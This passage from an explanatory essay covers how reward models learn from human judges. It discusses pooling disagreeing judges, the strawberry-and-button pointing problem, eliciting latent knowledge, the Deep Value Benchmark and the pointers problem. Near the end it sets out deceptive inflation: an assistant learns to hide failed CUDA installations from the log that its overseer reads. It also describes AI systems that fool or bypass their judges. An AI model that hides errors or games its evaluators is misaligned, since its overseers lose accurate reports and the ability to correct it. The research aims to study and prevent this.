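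They suspect that Stack Exchange voters' preferences conflict with those of the other judges in other ways too. That seems likely, since someone looking for an answer to a programming question wants different things from someone chatting to a bot. With more votes, the model would learn more about what the programmer wants than about what the bot's user wants.

The researchers then fine-tuned the largest model on three ordinary preference datasets in turn. The table shows the range of its accuracy across them.

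| Test | What decides the right choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena votes | Visitors' votes | 67–69% |
| Helpfulness (RMB) | GPT-4, with human checks | 79–82% |
| Chat (RewardBench) | Labels on pairs with a clear winner | 96–99% |
| High-quality but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | The planted fault | 87–90% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | The known solution | 77–83% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | The known answer | 60–64% |

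A developer could truthfully advertise the same model as 98% or 68% accurate, depending on the test. The chat section of RewardBench mostly pairs a good answer with a much weaker one, so judges rarely disagree. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues introduced in 2025, is harder, and the model must pick the best of four answers. At its release, models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

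The scores for LMArena (69%) and graduate-level science (64%) are similar but mean different things. The science questions have known answers, so a model could in principle get them all right. On LMArena, part of the shortfall from 100% arises because visitors disagree with one another. If they agree with one another about as often as they agree with experts, the highest achievable score could be anywhere from the low seventies to about 90%, so 69% might be close to the maximum or far below it.

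### Predicting a crowd and predicting a person

Language models can predict people's average moral ratings well. *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios and people's average ratings. Averaging makes a high correlation easier to achieve, as it did with CoVal's rubrics. So does a wide range of scenarios, because a model can get much of the correlation just by rating serious wrongs such as murder as worse than minor ones such as queue-jumping.

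Predicting how one person differs from the average is much harder. Recent studies have tried this with "digital twins", language models given detailed information about a real person. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia and colleagues collected about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. The twins were about 72% accurate on held-out questions, while people who answered the same questions again matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

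This sounds close to the human limit, but a predictor can be accurate without distinguishing between people. Suppose half of a group answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the other half answers 5. A predictor that predicts 4 for everyone is always one point off on a six-point range, so by a common measure it is 83% accurate, even though it can't identify who gave which answer. Peng, Toubia and colleagues found something similar across 19 further experiments in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). The twins were about 75% accurate, no better than models given only people's demographics. The correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' was about 0.2. The personal details raised this correlation, but only slightly.

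Including a person's recent choices in the model's input seems to help it predict their next one. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, which predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Its input for each prediction includes the participant's previous choices. They fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. On held-out participants, Centaur beat the models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks in almost every experiment. It also worked on tasks whose cover story or structure the researchers had changed.

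Critics question how humanlike Centaur is. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova and colleagues, 2025) accepts that it predicts well, but reports that its behaviour systematically diverges from people's when it has to generate all the choices itself. *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) reports that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people usually manage about seven. These differences matter a great deal to psychologists who want to replace participants with a simulation, and less to developers who only need to predict the next verdict. But they do give developers a reason to doubt a model's predictions on cases unlike those in its training data.

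Value profiles, the short descriptions in Sorensen's work on grouping judges, are meant to capture the useful information in a person's past judgements in words that person can read, such as "high tolerance for offensive language". In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict a person's other ratings from their profile. They trained it on half of the raters and tested it on the rest, so the test used new raters and ratings that hadn't gone into the profiles.

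Changing the profile can reverse the prediction. For choosing not to get a vaccine, the model gave a 92% chance of "moral" for someone who strongly believes in individual liberty, and a 94% chance of "immoral" for someone who puts the collective good first.

Past ratings predicted new ones better than profiles did. Demographics beat profiles only in a survey of political opinions, where knowing someone's political affiliation helped a lot. On judgements of toxic language, sorting everyone into two profiles kept 60% of the useful information in their past ratings, so most of the disagreement may come from differences in how easily people take offence. The results for chatbot preferences were too noisy to conclude much from, because that dataset had only about 8,000 ratings. Sorensen and colleagues warn that different values can explain the same ratings, so a profile can be partly a guess.

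Even an accurate profile helps only if the model can find the relevant part. Ghate and colleagues built artificial users from answers to the World Values Survey and gave reward models about 200 statements of each user's values, along with style preferences. With this full profile, the best model chose the right answer less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%, partly because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 got right when given just those statements. The models tended to choose an answer in the user's preferred style over one that matched the user's values.

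### Pooling judges who disagree

Most reward models aren't told who is judging, so training merges everyone's preferences into one score per answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, standard Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it wins when judges compare it with each of the others.

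The winner needn't be the majority's favourite. Suppose 100 judges compare three answers. A is blunt, B is tactful and C is evasive.

- 55 judges prefer A to B, and B to C.
- 45 judges prefer B to C, and C to A.

A is the first choice of 55 judges and beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so its average share of the vote is 55%. B gets 45% against A but 100% against C, so its average is 72.5%. C averages 22.5%. B has the highest Borda count, so it gets the highest score.

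If we fit the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes, B's score is about half a point higher than A's. The model then predicts that 63% of judges prefer B to A, but 55% actually prefer A. More data wouldn't correct this error, because one score per answer can't reproduce all three results.

B is arguably a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But it wins only because the developers included C, the evasive answer. Without C, A would have won by 55 to 45. The developers can therefore change which of two answers the model ranks higher by adding a third that nobody likes best.

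Judges can also change the result by lying. If the 55 who prefer A claim to like C better than B, B's average falls to 45%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of the Borda count. A crowdworker who sees a few random pairs is unlikely to lie this way, but an organised group might.

Pooling people's judgements also hides how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the information takes one unit of benefit from each of the 80% who don't need it and gives each of the others ten, including it brings an average benefit of 1.2 units per user, but 80% of users would prefer an answer without it.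 The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ratings like PRISM's might help.

Developers can at least detect that they have pooled judgements made by different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of their method, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation when they trained on the helpfulness judgements alone, 77% on the harmlessness judgements alone, and only 53% on both together. The figure fell even though the model had no information about which question each judge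 had answered.

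## Testing which concept the examples picked out

A model can match its judges on every held-out case and still have learned the wrong concept, because the judges' verdicts usually fit more than one concept. To find out which one the model has learned, developers need to know which other concepts fit the verdicts and how strongly training favours them.

### The strawberry and the button

In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with people who want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach the AI what they mean, one person places various objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Later the AI will have to supply an object of its own.

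Each label comes at the end of a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, the first person carries it to the pedestal, and the second person sees it, decides it is a strawberry and presses the button. The developers want the examples to pick out the strawberry, but the examples may fit later steps, such as the second person's decision or the button press, just as well.

| What happens | Strawberry on the pedestal? | Does she think so? | Does something press the button? |
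|---|---|---|---|
| He puts down a real strawberry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He puts down a scarf | No | No | No |
| He puts down a plastic strawberry that fools her | No | Yes | Yes |
| He puts down a scarf, and she slips on a banana peel and hits the button | No | No | Yes |

If the examples are all like the first two rows, the three concepts fit equally well. A single plastic strawberry makes "what she thinks is a strawberry" fit better than "strawberry". Once the banana peel is added, only "what gets the button pressed" fits every label.

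The order of the causes explains this. Strawberries affect whether the button gets pressed, so a concept of what gets the button pressed already takes them into account. The button has no effect on the fruit, so no concept of strawberries can account for a slip on a banana peel. Arbital concludes that if an AI understands the whole chain, the concept that best predicts the labels will always be whatever gets the button pressed. An AI that pursued this concept might make a convincing plastic strawberry, or build a small robot to press the button.

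A less capable AI might know a lot about fruit and very little about the woman. "Strawberry" would then be the best concept available to it, and the AI would pass the developers' tests. The problem would appear in a successor that understood her better, so a good result for one model is limited evidence about the next. Language models may already understand people well enough for this problem to arise, since they were trained on a great deal of text about how people get fooled.

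### What predictable mistakes are worth

We can estimate how strongly the labels favour the judge's psychology. Suppose that judges are fooled in 2% of cases, and that anyone who understood them well could tell which cases those were. A model that has learned the true concept of harm knows that the judges are wrong 2% of the time, but not when. The best it can do is give a probability of 98% to the correct label every time. Its average penalty, measured in bits, is

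−(0.98 × log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 × log₂ 0.02) ≈ 0.14 per label

A perfect model of the judge also predicts the judge's mistakes, so its penalty is zero. This saves about 0.14 bits per label, or 1,400 bits over 10,000 labels and 141,000 bits over a million.

A learner that prefers simple explanations will weigh this saving against the extra complexity of modelling the judge. If the judge's psychology takes K more bits to specify than harm does, it becomes the better explanation after about K / 0.14 labels, or about 71,000 labels if K is 10,000. But a broadly trained model may already have a concept of what people like the judge believe. Specifying that concept might then take only 20 extra bits, enough to pick one concept out of a million, and 141 labels would be sufficient, including only about three mistakes.

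The result depends on the mistakes being predictable. If judges make errors at random, a model of the judge can't predict them either, so it saves no bits and the simpler concept keeps its advantage however many labels the developers collect. Real errors are probably partly predictable. If, for example, the mistakes all occur in a recognisable 4% of cases, such as very confident answers about medicine, and the judge gets half of those wrong, the model of the judge has a penalty of one bit on those cases and none on the rest. That averages 0.04 bits a label, which still saves 0.10 bits a label compared with the simpler concept.

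More careful judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. If they are predictably fooled in only 0.2% of cases, the saving falls to about 0.02 bits per label, a seventh of its earlier value, but a million labels still favour the judge's psychology by about 21,000 bits.

Engineers don't train networks by counting bits, so the figures show only the direction of the pressure and roughly how it grows. Some evidence suggests that networks resist this pressure. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that networks tend to fit simpler patterns earlier in training. It also discusses a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues, who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models avoided some of the weaker models' errors but copied others. They did better if they had first trained on unlabelled material related to the task,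 which suggests that a concept is easier to select when the model already represents it prominently. Harris and colleagues expect errors to persist when a simple rule predicts many of the labels, as "agree with the user" does when judges like people to agree with them.

### Learning from a few examples

With only 30 labels, a model of the judge saves about 4 bits, so a very small dataset may favour the intended concept. This is part of the appeal of few-shot learning, in which a system learns a concept from a few examples. An AI might explore a simulated world without labels until it understood how structures behave. Engineers could then show it a few good bridges and tell it to build more.

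However, a small dataset leaves more room for other mistakes. An image classifier may learn the texture of a dog's fur and ignore its outline, or treat the grass behind the dog as part of what makes it a dog. Similarly, a system that has seen six good bridges may use the colour grey as a sign that a bridge is good. Broad training makes some of these mistakes less likely, much as more labels would, but it doesn't guarantee that the system divides up the world as people do. The six bridges might resemble one another most in some property that no engineer has ever thought about.

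It is also odd to rely on the system not to infer where its examples came from. People chose those cases, so developers would be safe only while the system failed to find the true explanation of its dataset.

A human listener does notice, and this helps her learn the intended concept. When a father points at a spaniel on a lawn and says "dog", his daughter doesn't conclude that the word covers the lawn, because she has some idea of what he is trying to tell her. If he points at the neighbour by mistake, she can tell, and she doesn't include the neighbour in the concept. She treats each example as evidence of what he means. An AI that interpreted labels this way could learn that the scarf was an accident, even though the button went down.

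One alignment researcher looked in the philosophy of language for an account of how listeners infer what speakers mean that was precise enough to program, but did not find one. Much of the literature is about what makes a sentence refer to one thing and not another, such as which of two women called Vanya Ivanova a speaker is talking about. Work on how listeners infer meaning, in the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice, is closer to what he needed but not precise enough. Testing such a program is also circular, because developers need a standard for inferring people's intentions well, and that standard seems to depend on what people want, which is what the developers were hoping to learn.

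He also came to doubt that "human values" refers to one definite thing. People have a word for trees, but they may disagree about whether it covers an acorn, a sprouting seed in a plastic bag or a log without its bark, and one person may give different answers on different days. A critic replied that an isolated people living among trees would surely develop a word for them, and that babies learn such words from so few examples that they can't have started with nothing. The critic doesn't see unclear boundaries as a problem, since statisticians can describe a cluster of points exactly while remaining unsure whether the points on its edge belong to it.

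The critic seems right about trees, and probably about the central cases of harm. But a company that trains a chatbot needs a predictor that also works on borderline answers, and a few examples may fit several reasonable concepts of harm that differ on those answers.

### Translating what the model knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a related problem that could arise even if the judges never made a mistake. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people judge whether the forecast looks good. The actions can be too complicated for people to follow, so a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake may look as good on camera as one that protects it.

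The predictor would probably represent the swap somewhere, since it needs to in order to forecast the video. So the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly:

- The **direct translator** finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts it into words.
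- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video, and says that.

They disagree only when a person watching the video would be wrong, and those are the cases the developers wanted a reporter for. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The report is structured as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a situation where it would fail. The builder first suggests improving the training data by having the person who operates the vault plan a trick that other people wouldn't notice, then label the case herself. This rules out a reporter that simulates a typical viewer. But a reporter could instead simulate a viewer who thinks of everything a person could think of, and it would give wrong answers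 only about tricks that depend on facts no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more facts, but the breaker replies that training a predictor might take far fewer resources than getting people to understand what it has learned.

Then the builder tries to make the human simulator more expensive to learn:

| Penalise the reporter for | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
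|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs only a dictionary, and the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor's concepts are alien enough, the dictionary is longer |
| Computing time | It can look up an answer that the predictor has already worked out | In a large enough predictor, looking it up takes longer than imitating a person |
| Using late results | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | Sometimes it can tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true |

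The last row is the strawberry problem again, because the strategy tries to stop the reporter from using anything too far along the chain of causes. The breaker's counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. People are then certain to think the diamond is still there, even though its fate is undecided. A reporter that looks for the earliest possible answer can therefore learn to say that the diamond is safe.

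The breaker only has to describe a possible failure, however unlikely, so these failures don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would translate honestly on hard ones. They want a method that works in the worst case because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI might otherwise stop working soon afterwards.

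They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. Some has come from looking inside language models. Harris and colleagues cite studies showing that a model's internal activity can reveal whether a statement is true, even when its output is misleading, and that researchers can find these signals without labels. This is good evidence that models often contain information missing from their output. It doesn't show that training on human answers would produce a reporter that uses that information.

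Harris and colleagues propose telling the model how reliable its evaluator is. In one of their experiments, a model had to classify a user's answer to a simple addition as correct or incorrect. During training it earned one point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting it, depending on the simulated evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt described. They then tested the model with a prompt describing an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all. The model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled descriptions. Three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement.

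That is encouraging, but the training was easier than the problem it was meant to represent. Over the lower half of the range, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than accepting it, so the model had already been rewarded for honesty. The researchers could also describe exactly how their evaluator went wrong, because they had designed the fault. In a second experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted writing, labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. It scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% after ordinary training, but the model had scored 82.0% before any of this training. The scores also came from an AI system closely related to the one that wrote the slanted training texts, so it may have favoured that system's style.

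### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) directly tests which of two concepts a language model learns from a set of choices. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and these doctors all happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that has understood the patient will recommend doctors in any specialty who explain things well, but one that hasn't may recommend any family doctor.

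The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. Each test pairs two values with two surface features. In one test, a user chooses between AI tools for legal work. The tool he picks always avoids harming people and gives frequent feedback, while the one he rejects corrects past errors and gives feedback only when necessary. After several such choices, the researchers swap the features, so that the tool that avoids harm gives feedback only when necessary and the tool that corrects errors gives it frequently. The model must predict which he would choose. Its score is the share of cases in which it picks the tool that matches the user's earlier choices in value rather than in surface feature, so guessing would score 0.50.

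Six of the values are duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice and keeping faith with people. The other five, such as tradition and security, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The researchers combined the values with 20 surface features in eight fields, including health care, finance and law. Each model answered about 12,000 questions, with up to 40 earlier choices in the prompt.

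The nine models scored 0.30 on average, and all did worse than chance, which means they usually followed the surface feature. The table ranks them by score with the ordinary prompt. It also gives their scores on a smaller sample when the researchers told them to go by the user's underlying values or asked them to reason first.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow values | Reasoning first |
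|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall, although the smaller model did better in only three of the five comparisons within a model family. Adding examples made no real difference, which makes sense because every example contained the same coincidence. Reasoning lowered the scores, apparently because the models' explanations repeatedly mentioned the surface features. Scores also varied by value, from 0.51 for tradition to well below the average for fidelity and self-improvement. All nine models are now old, so we can't infer from these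 results how current models would do.

The researchers checked their materials with people in three ways. Crowdworkers could tell the deep values from the chosen surface features with 91% accuracy. When told which value a user preferred, they predicted the intended choice in 91% of 200 trials. When told which two combinations of value and feature the options represented, they matched each option to its combination correctly in 98% of 210 trials. Language models did about as well on the last two tasks, at 95% and 99%. So the models could recognise a value in an option when told what to look for, but failed to infer it from the user's choices.

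But nobody gave people the main test, so we don't know whether they would beat 0.30. They might not, because a user who has chosen frequent feedback every time may simply like frequent feedback, and the feature is often easier to see than the value. In the legal example, the tool that corrects communication errors may well prevent harm too, whereas the amount of feedback it gives is obvious. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value isn't always the reasonable guess, and suggest that we may learn more from differences between models than from the scores themselves. Their strongest reply is that the scores stayed below chance even when they told the models to follow the values, which made the aim clear.

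### From prompts to trained predictors

The benchmark uses in-context learning, where the examples are in the prompt and the network's weights don't change. Some judgement predictors, such as digital twins, also work from information in the prompt, so the results apply fairly directly to them. The results also suggest what a model tends to detect first, which may affect how it learns when engineers adjust its weights.

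They don't show what a predictor would learn from a large preference dataset, where the value and the feature rarely coincide perfectly. If the two favour different responses in 5% of 10,000 comparisons, the model has 500 cases that support one explanation over the other, whereas the benchmark's prompts contain none. The Stack Exchange models in *WorldPM* relied heavily on length at first and less as training went on, as one would expect if such cases gradually correct the model. But Ghate and colleagues found that reward models, too, tended to prefer the right style to the right values. Ashkinaze and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning could teach models to follow the value.

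### Ways to separate the concepts

Developers can borrow the benchmark's method. They list the concepts that might fit their labels, look for cases where only some of those concepts apply, and collect more judgements there. If two concepts differ in 2% of cases, a random sample needs about 50 labels to find one such case, so a deliberate search needs far fewer. But developers have to think of a rival concept before they can test for it, so they won't look for cases that separate harm from a property they have never considered.

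Somebody also has to label these cases correctly. Ten thousand labels with a 2% error rate contain about 200 mistakes. If a better-informed person corrects them all, the labels match actual harm perfectly and no longer match the first judge's beliefs. But they also match the second person's beliefs perfectly, and as soon as something fools her into mislabelling a case, her beliefs will fit the labels better than harm does.

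Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about reducing such errors. They suggest penalising a model only when its answer is clearly worse than an alternative, so that it doesn't have to copy every quirk of the judges. A second AI could point out how a judge might be wrong, and the developers could drop the case if the judge was no longer sure. They could also find and recheck the few labels with an unusually large influence on the model. These methods help most if training already leans towards the right concept and only a few bad labels push it the other way.

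The system could also ask people which concept they meant. It has to ask in words, because an experiment can confirm the wrong concept. If the system makes a plastic strawberry that fools the woman, she presses the button. A question like "Do you want a real strawberry, or would anything that looks like one do?" is easy to answer. But the system must describe the alternatives in terms people understand, which could be hard for a concept that people don't have.

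A more cautious system could stay close to the examples it has seen. If the strawberries in training all came from one supermarket, it would buy the same brand from the same shop. Staying close is a sensible way to get a strawberry, but it is less useful for a chatbot, whose users keep asking new questions. "Close" also needs a definition, because a fake cure may be very similar to a real one in everything but its effect on the patient.

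Finally, developers can look inside the network for signs that it is using a model of the judge. Arbital considers an algorithm that must relate the labels to the object on the pedestal without going through the woman's beliefs or the force on the button. But a sufficiently complicated description of the object, covering its gloss, its colour and the exact pattern of its seeds, might amount to a description of what fools her. The developers could limit the concept's complexity, or watch for parts of it that belong to the model of her. Arbital suggests testing these ideas first on a simulated judge who makes regular mistakes, with a button that the AI can press for itself.

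In a simulation, the developers know which strawberries are plastic, so they can see whether the restriction worked. With real judges, they would still need some cases where they knew the truth and the judge didn't.

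## Facts the judges cannot see

Developers can arrange such cases for strawberries, but people also care about things that nobody can check. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country the news rarely covers. Unless the AI already knows that this matters, it has no reason to show him the mass graves, so he ranks that world about as high as one without the genocide. The pictures of a few other worlds happen to include a news broadcast about mass graves. He ranks those worlds low, so the AI may conclude that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

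His answers were sincere, and he knew what he wanted. But an AI can avoid a low ranking either by preventing the killing or by keeping it off the news, and keeping it off the news may be much easier.

### Caring about what one can't observe

People care about how things are, not only about how things look to them. A mother whose son went missing ten years ago hopes he is alive and happy somewhere. Letters forged in his name might comfort her, but they wouldn't make him alive and happy, and she may never find out whether he is.

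Her son's happiness is a latent variable, a quantity in someone's picture of the world that the person infers rather than observes directly. Wentworth argues that most of what people value is of this kind. We infer even trees and cars from the light that reaches our eyes, and we can infer wrongly, as when an apparent smile is really a grimace.

Let x stand for the facts, u(x) for how much the mother values them, and o for what she has seen. Her judgement then reflects

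E[u(x) | o]

which is her expected value of u, given what she has seen. Suppose that u is 100 if her son is well and 0 if he is dead, and that a letter in his handwriting makes her 95% sure that he is well. She will rate a real letter and a good forgery at 95 each. The developers want to learn u, but their records contain only her estimates of it.

They wouldn't learn much more from her behaviour. Wentworth says he values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai, but nothing he does affects that person in a way he can predict, so no one could tell from his choices that he cares. He also imagines paying a company to engrave his name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. He would be unhappy if the company left his name off, but he might never find out, and he would presumably give it a good review either way.

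Judges could rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results, but they would then have to predict what the actions would lead to, which is often harder. They couldn't assess some actions at all because they would lack the necessary concepts, just as a medieval farmer couldn't have assessed a plan that relied on genetic engineering.

### What more judgements could cure

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) separates several difficulties that Wentworth's essay discusses together. More judgements would help with only some of them.

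Adding judges can make up for missing evidence only if some of them have that evidence. If one judge in ten had seen the news broadcast, a large enough group would reveal that people care about the graves. But if all the judges rely on pictures that don't show the graves, even a million judges will miss them, and the AI will only learn more precisely what people think of the pictures.

A judge's concept may also refer to something that doesn't exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. There may be nothing to do for the ghosts, since none exist, but the person's other values may depend on believing in them. Demski imagines people who try to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and who give this as their reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering their relatives. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep these rules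 and drop the explanation. Or they might give up everything they had justified by the ghosts and keep whatever else they valued, such as dancing. They might also try to work out which values they would have come to hold without the belief.

Developers could ask these people in advance what they would do, but they wouldn't trust their first reaction and would want time to think. Collecting more judgements would capture that reaction without showing whether they would stand by it. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay points out that people don't have a fixed picture of the world, so their values should apply to every picture they might come to accept. This makes the problem look less severe, and it works well for ordinary changes of mind. For example, people who stopped believing that bad air caused disease still wanted their children to recover. It works less well for the ghosts, where the new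 picture removes the reason for the value.

A third difficulty is that the AI's concepts may divide the world differently from ours. Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as if it were one hidden condition, though many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI might model each of these problems in detail and have no single concept of depression, so it couldn't identify what people wanted it to cure.

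More judgements help most here, because a few thousand diagnoses would show the AI which combinations of symptoms people call depression. But if the AI aims only to match people's diagnoses, it could succeed by convincing depressed people that they have recovered. Demski suggests that the AI should instead estimate how depressed someone actually is, as people understand depression. People can accept that someone else judges this better than they do. For example, most of us would trust a psychiatrist with a Nobel Prize for research on depression over our own impression of how depressed a friend is.

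A commenter on the essay expected this difficulty to disappear because an advanced AI would understand what people mean by English words. Another disagreed, suggesting that an AI's concept of a fusion power generator might include the most efficient way to produce fusion but not the safety features people take for granted. Language models have since strengthened the first commenter's case, at least for concepts that people write about often. But even a model that understands the word "genocide" perfectly can't learn from judges' rankings of pictures that they would have objected to a genocide they didn't see.

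### A worked example

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this lack of evidence mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers learn a reward from people's choices and train a system to maximise it. They assumed that the system sees everything, while the judge sees only part of what happened and chooses by applying the Boltzmann formula to the value she expects each option to have. This idealises the judge, since real people also make other mistakes.

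In one of their examples, an AI assistant has installed a graphics driver on a woman's computer. The driver is worth 1 point to her. The assistant can now try to install CUDA, software that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points, and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also use a command that keeps error messages out of the log. She dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead.

She judges the assistant by reading the log. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, she thinks the assistant is as likely to have failed and hidden the error as not to have tried.

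| What happened | Log entry about CUDA | Actual value | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeded | Success | 11 | 11 |
| It failed, and the assistant logged the error | Error | −4 | −4 |
| It failed, and the assistant hid the error | None | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant didn't try | None | 1 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of −5 and 1. If half of all attempts succeed, trying and logging any error is worth (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 points on average. Trying and hiding any error is worth (11 − 5) / 2 = 3, but to her it appears to be worth (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5. The assistant therefore learns to hide its errors. Honest logging would look better to her only if she were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

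Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A system shows it if its behaviour makes the judge overestimate the results more, on average, than the best possible behaviour would, and looks better to her as a result. The system doesn't have to intend to deceive, because training rewards whatever makes the log look good.

Suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose that only 10% of attempts succeed, and that she is 90% sure an empty log means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but stopping leaves an empty log, which looks like −4.4 points to her. Trying openly is worth only −2.5 on average, but it looks better to her than stopping, and slightly better than trying and hiding the errors, at about −2.9. So the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, because she can see that nothing is hidden, and she ends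 up 3.5 points worse off on average than if it had stopped.

This is overjustification, in which the judge is led to underestimate the results less, but doing so makes the results worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail. His supervisor is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what he should do next.

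They proved that, in their model, this kind of training can go wrong only in these two ways, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. If the behaviour that looks best to the judge isn't really the best, it must show at least one of the two failures compared with any behaviour that is the best but doesn't look it. The proof already assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more wouldn't help.

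The judge in these examples doesn't know how the assistant usually behaves. If she knew that it always tried and always hid its errors, she would realise that an empty log meant failure, and hiding the errors wouldn't fool her. Few people know an AI system that well. They may not even read everything they are shown, since checking an agent's full record can take more time than they have. A busy judge is nearly as likely to miss an error on line 4,000 of a log as one that was never logged. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the same analysis to AI agents for these reasons.

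### Correcting for what the judge saw

If developers knew what the judge saw and what she believed when she saw it, they could look for values that would have led someone with those beliefs to make her choices. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated judge in four cases. Ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of them, while training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three.

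The exception was the first CUDA case. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command for hiding errors, so her choices show only the average value she places on success with the command and success without it. The same choices could come from someone who dislikes the command or someone who loves it, as long as the average is the same. The data were similarly ambiguous in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attributed the good result there to luck.

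Real developers would also have to find out what each judge believed, which is hard to do for thousands of crowdworkers. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler method for some cases, training the reward model on only what the judge saw. If the model is trained on the full record, the hidden error is paired with the judge's approval, and the model may learn that hidden errors are fine. If it is trained on only the log, it learns that she dislikes errors. When it is later given the full record, it may detect the hidden error and give a lower score. The method assumes that the reward model can't infer more from the log than the judge can, and the paper claims only that it could work in theory.

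### Helping the judges check

The obvious remedy is to show the judges more information. This is easy if the missing fact is in a file the developers forgot to include, but often the judge must search for it. An AI system could help with the search. Such help would be very effective under an assumption Demski discusses, that every bad plan is open to some objection that would make a person reject it. AI assistants could then look for objections, and people would only have to recognise a good one.

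In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested assisted judging on 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers. Crowdworkers decided whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of more reliable human raters. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, their majority verdicts 80.6%, and an AI system that searched the web 87.7%.

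However, the AI's confidence was low for 280 of the sentences. It was right on 60.5% of those, while the crowdworkers' majority verdicts were right on 71.3%. The researchers used the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when crowdworkers could also see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected.

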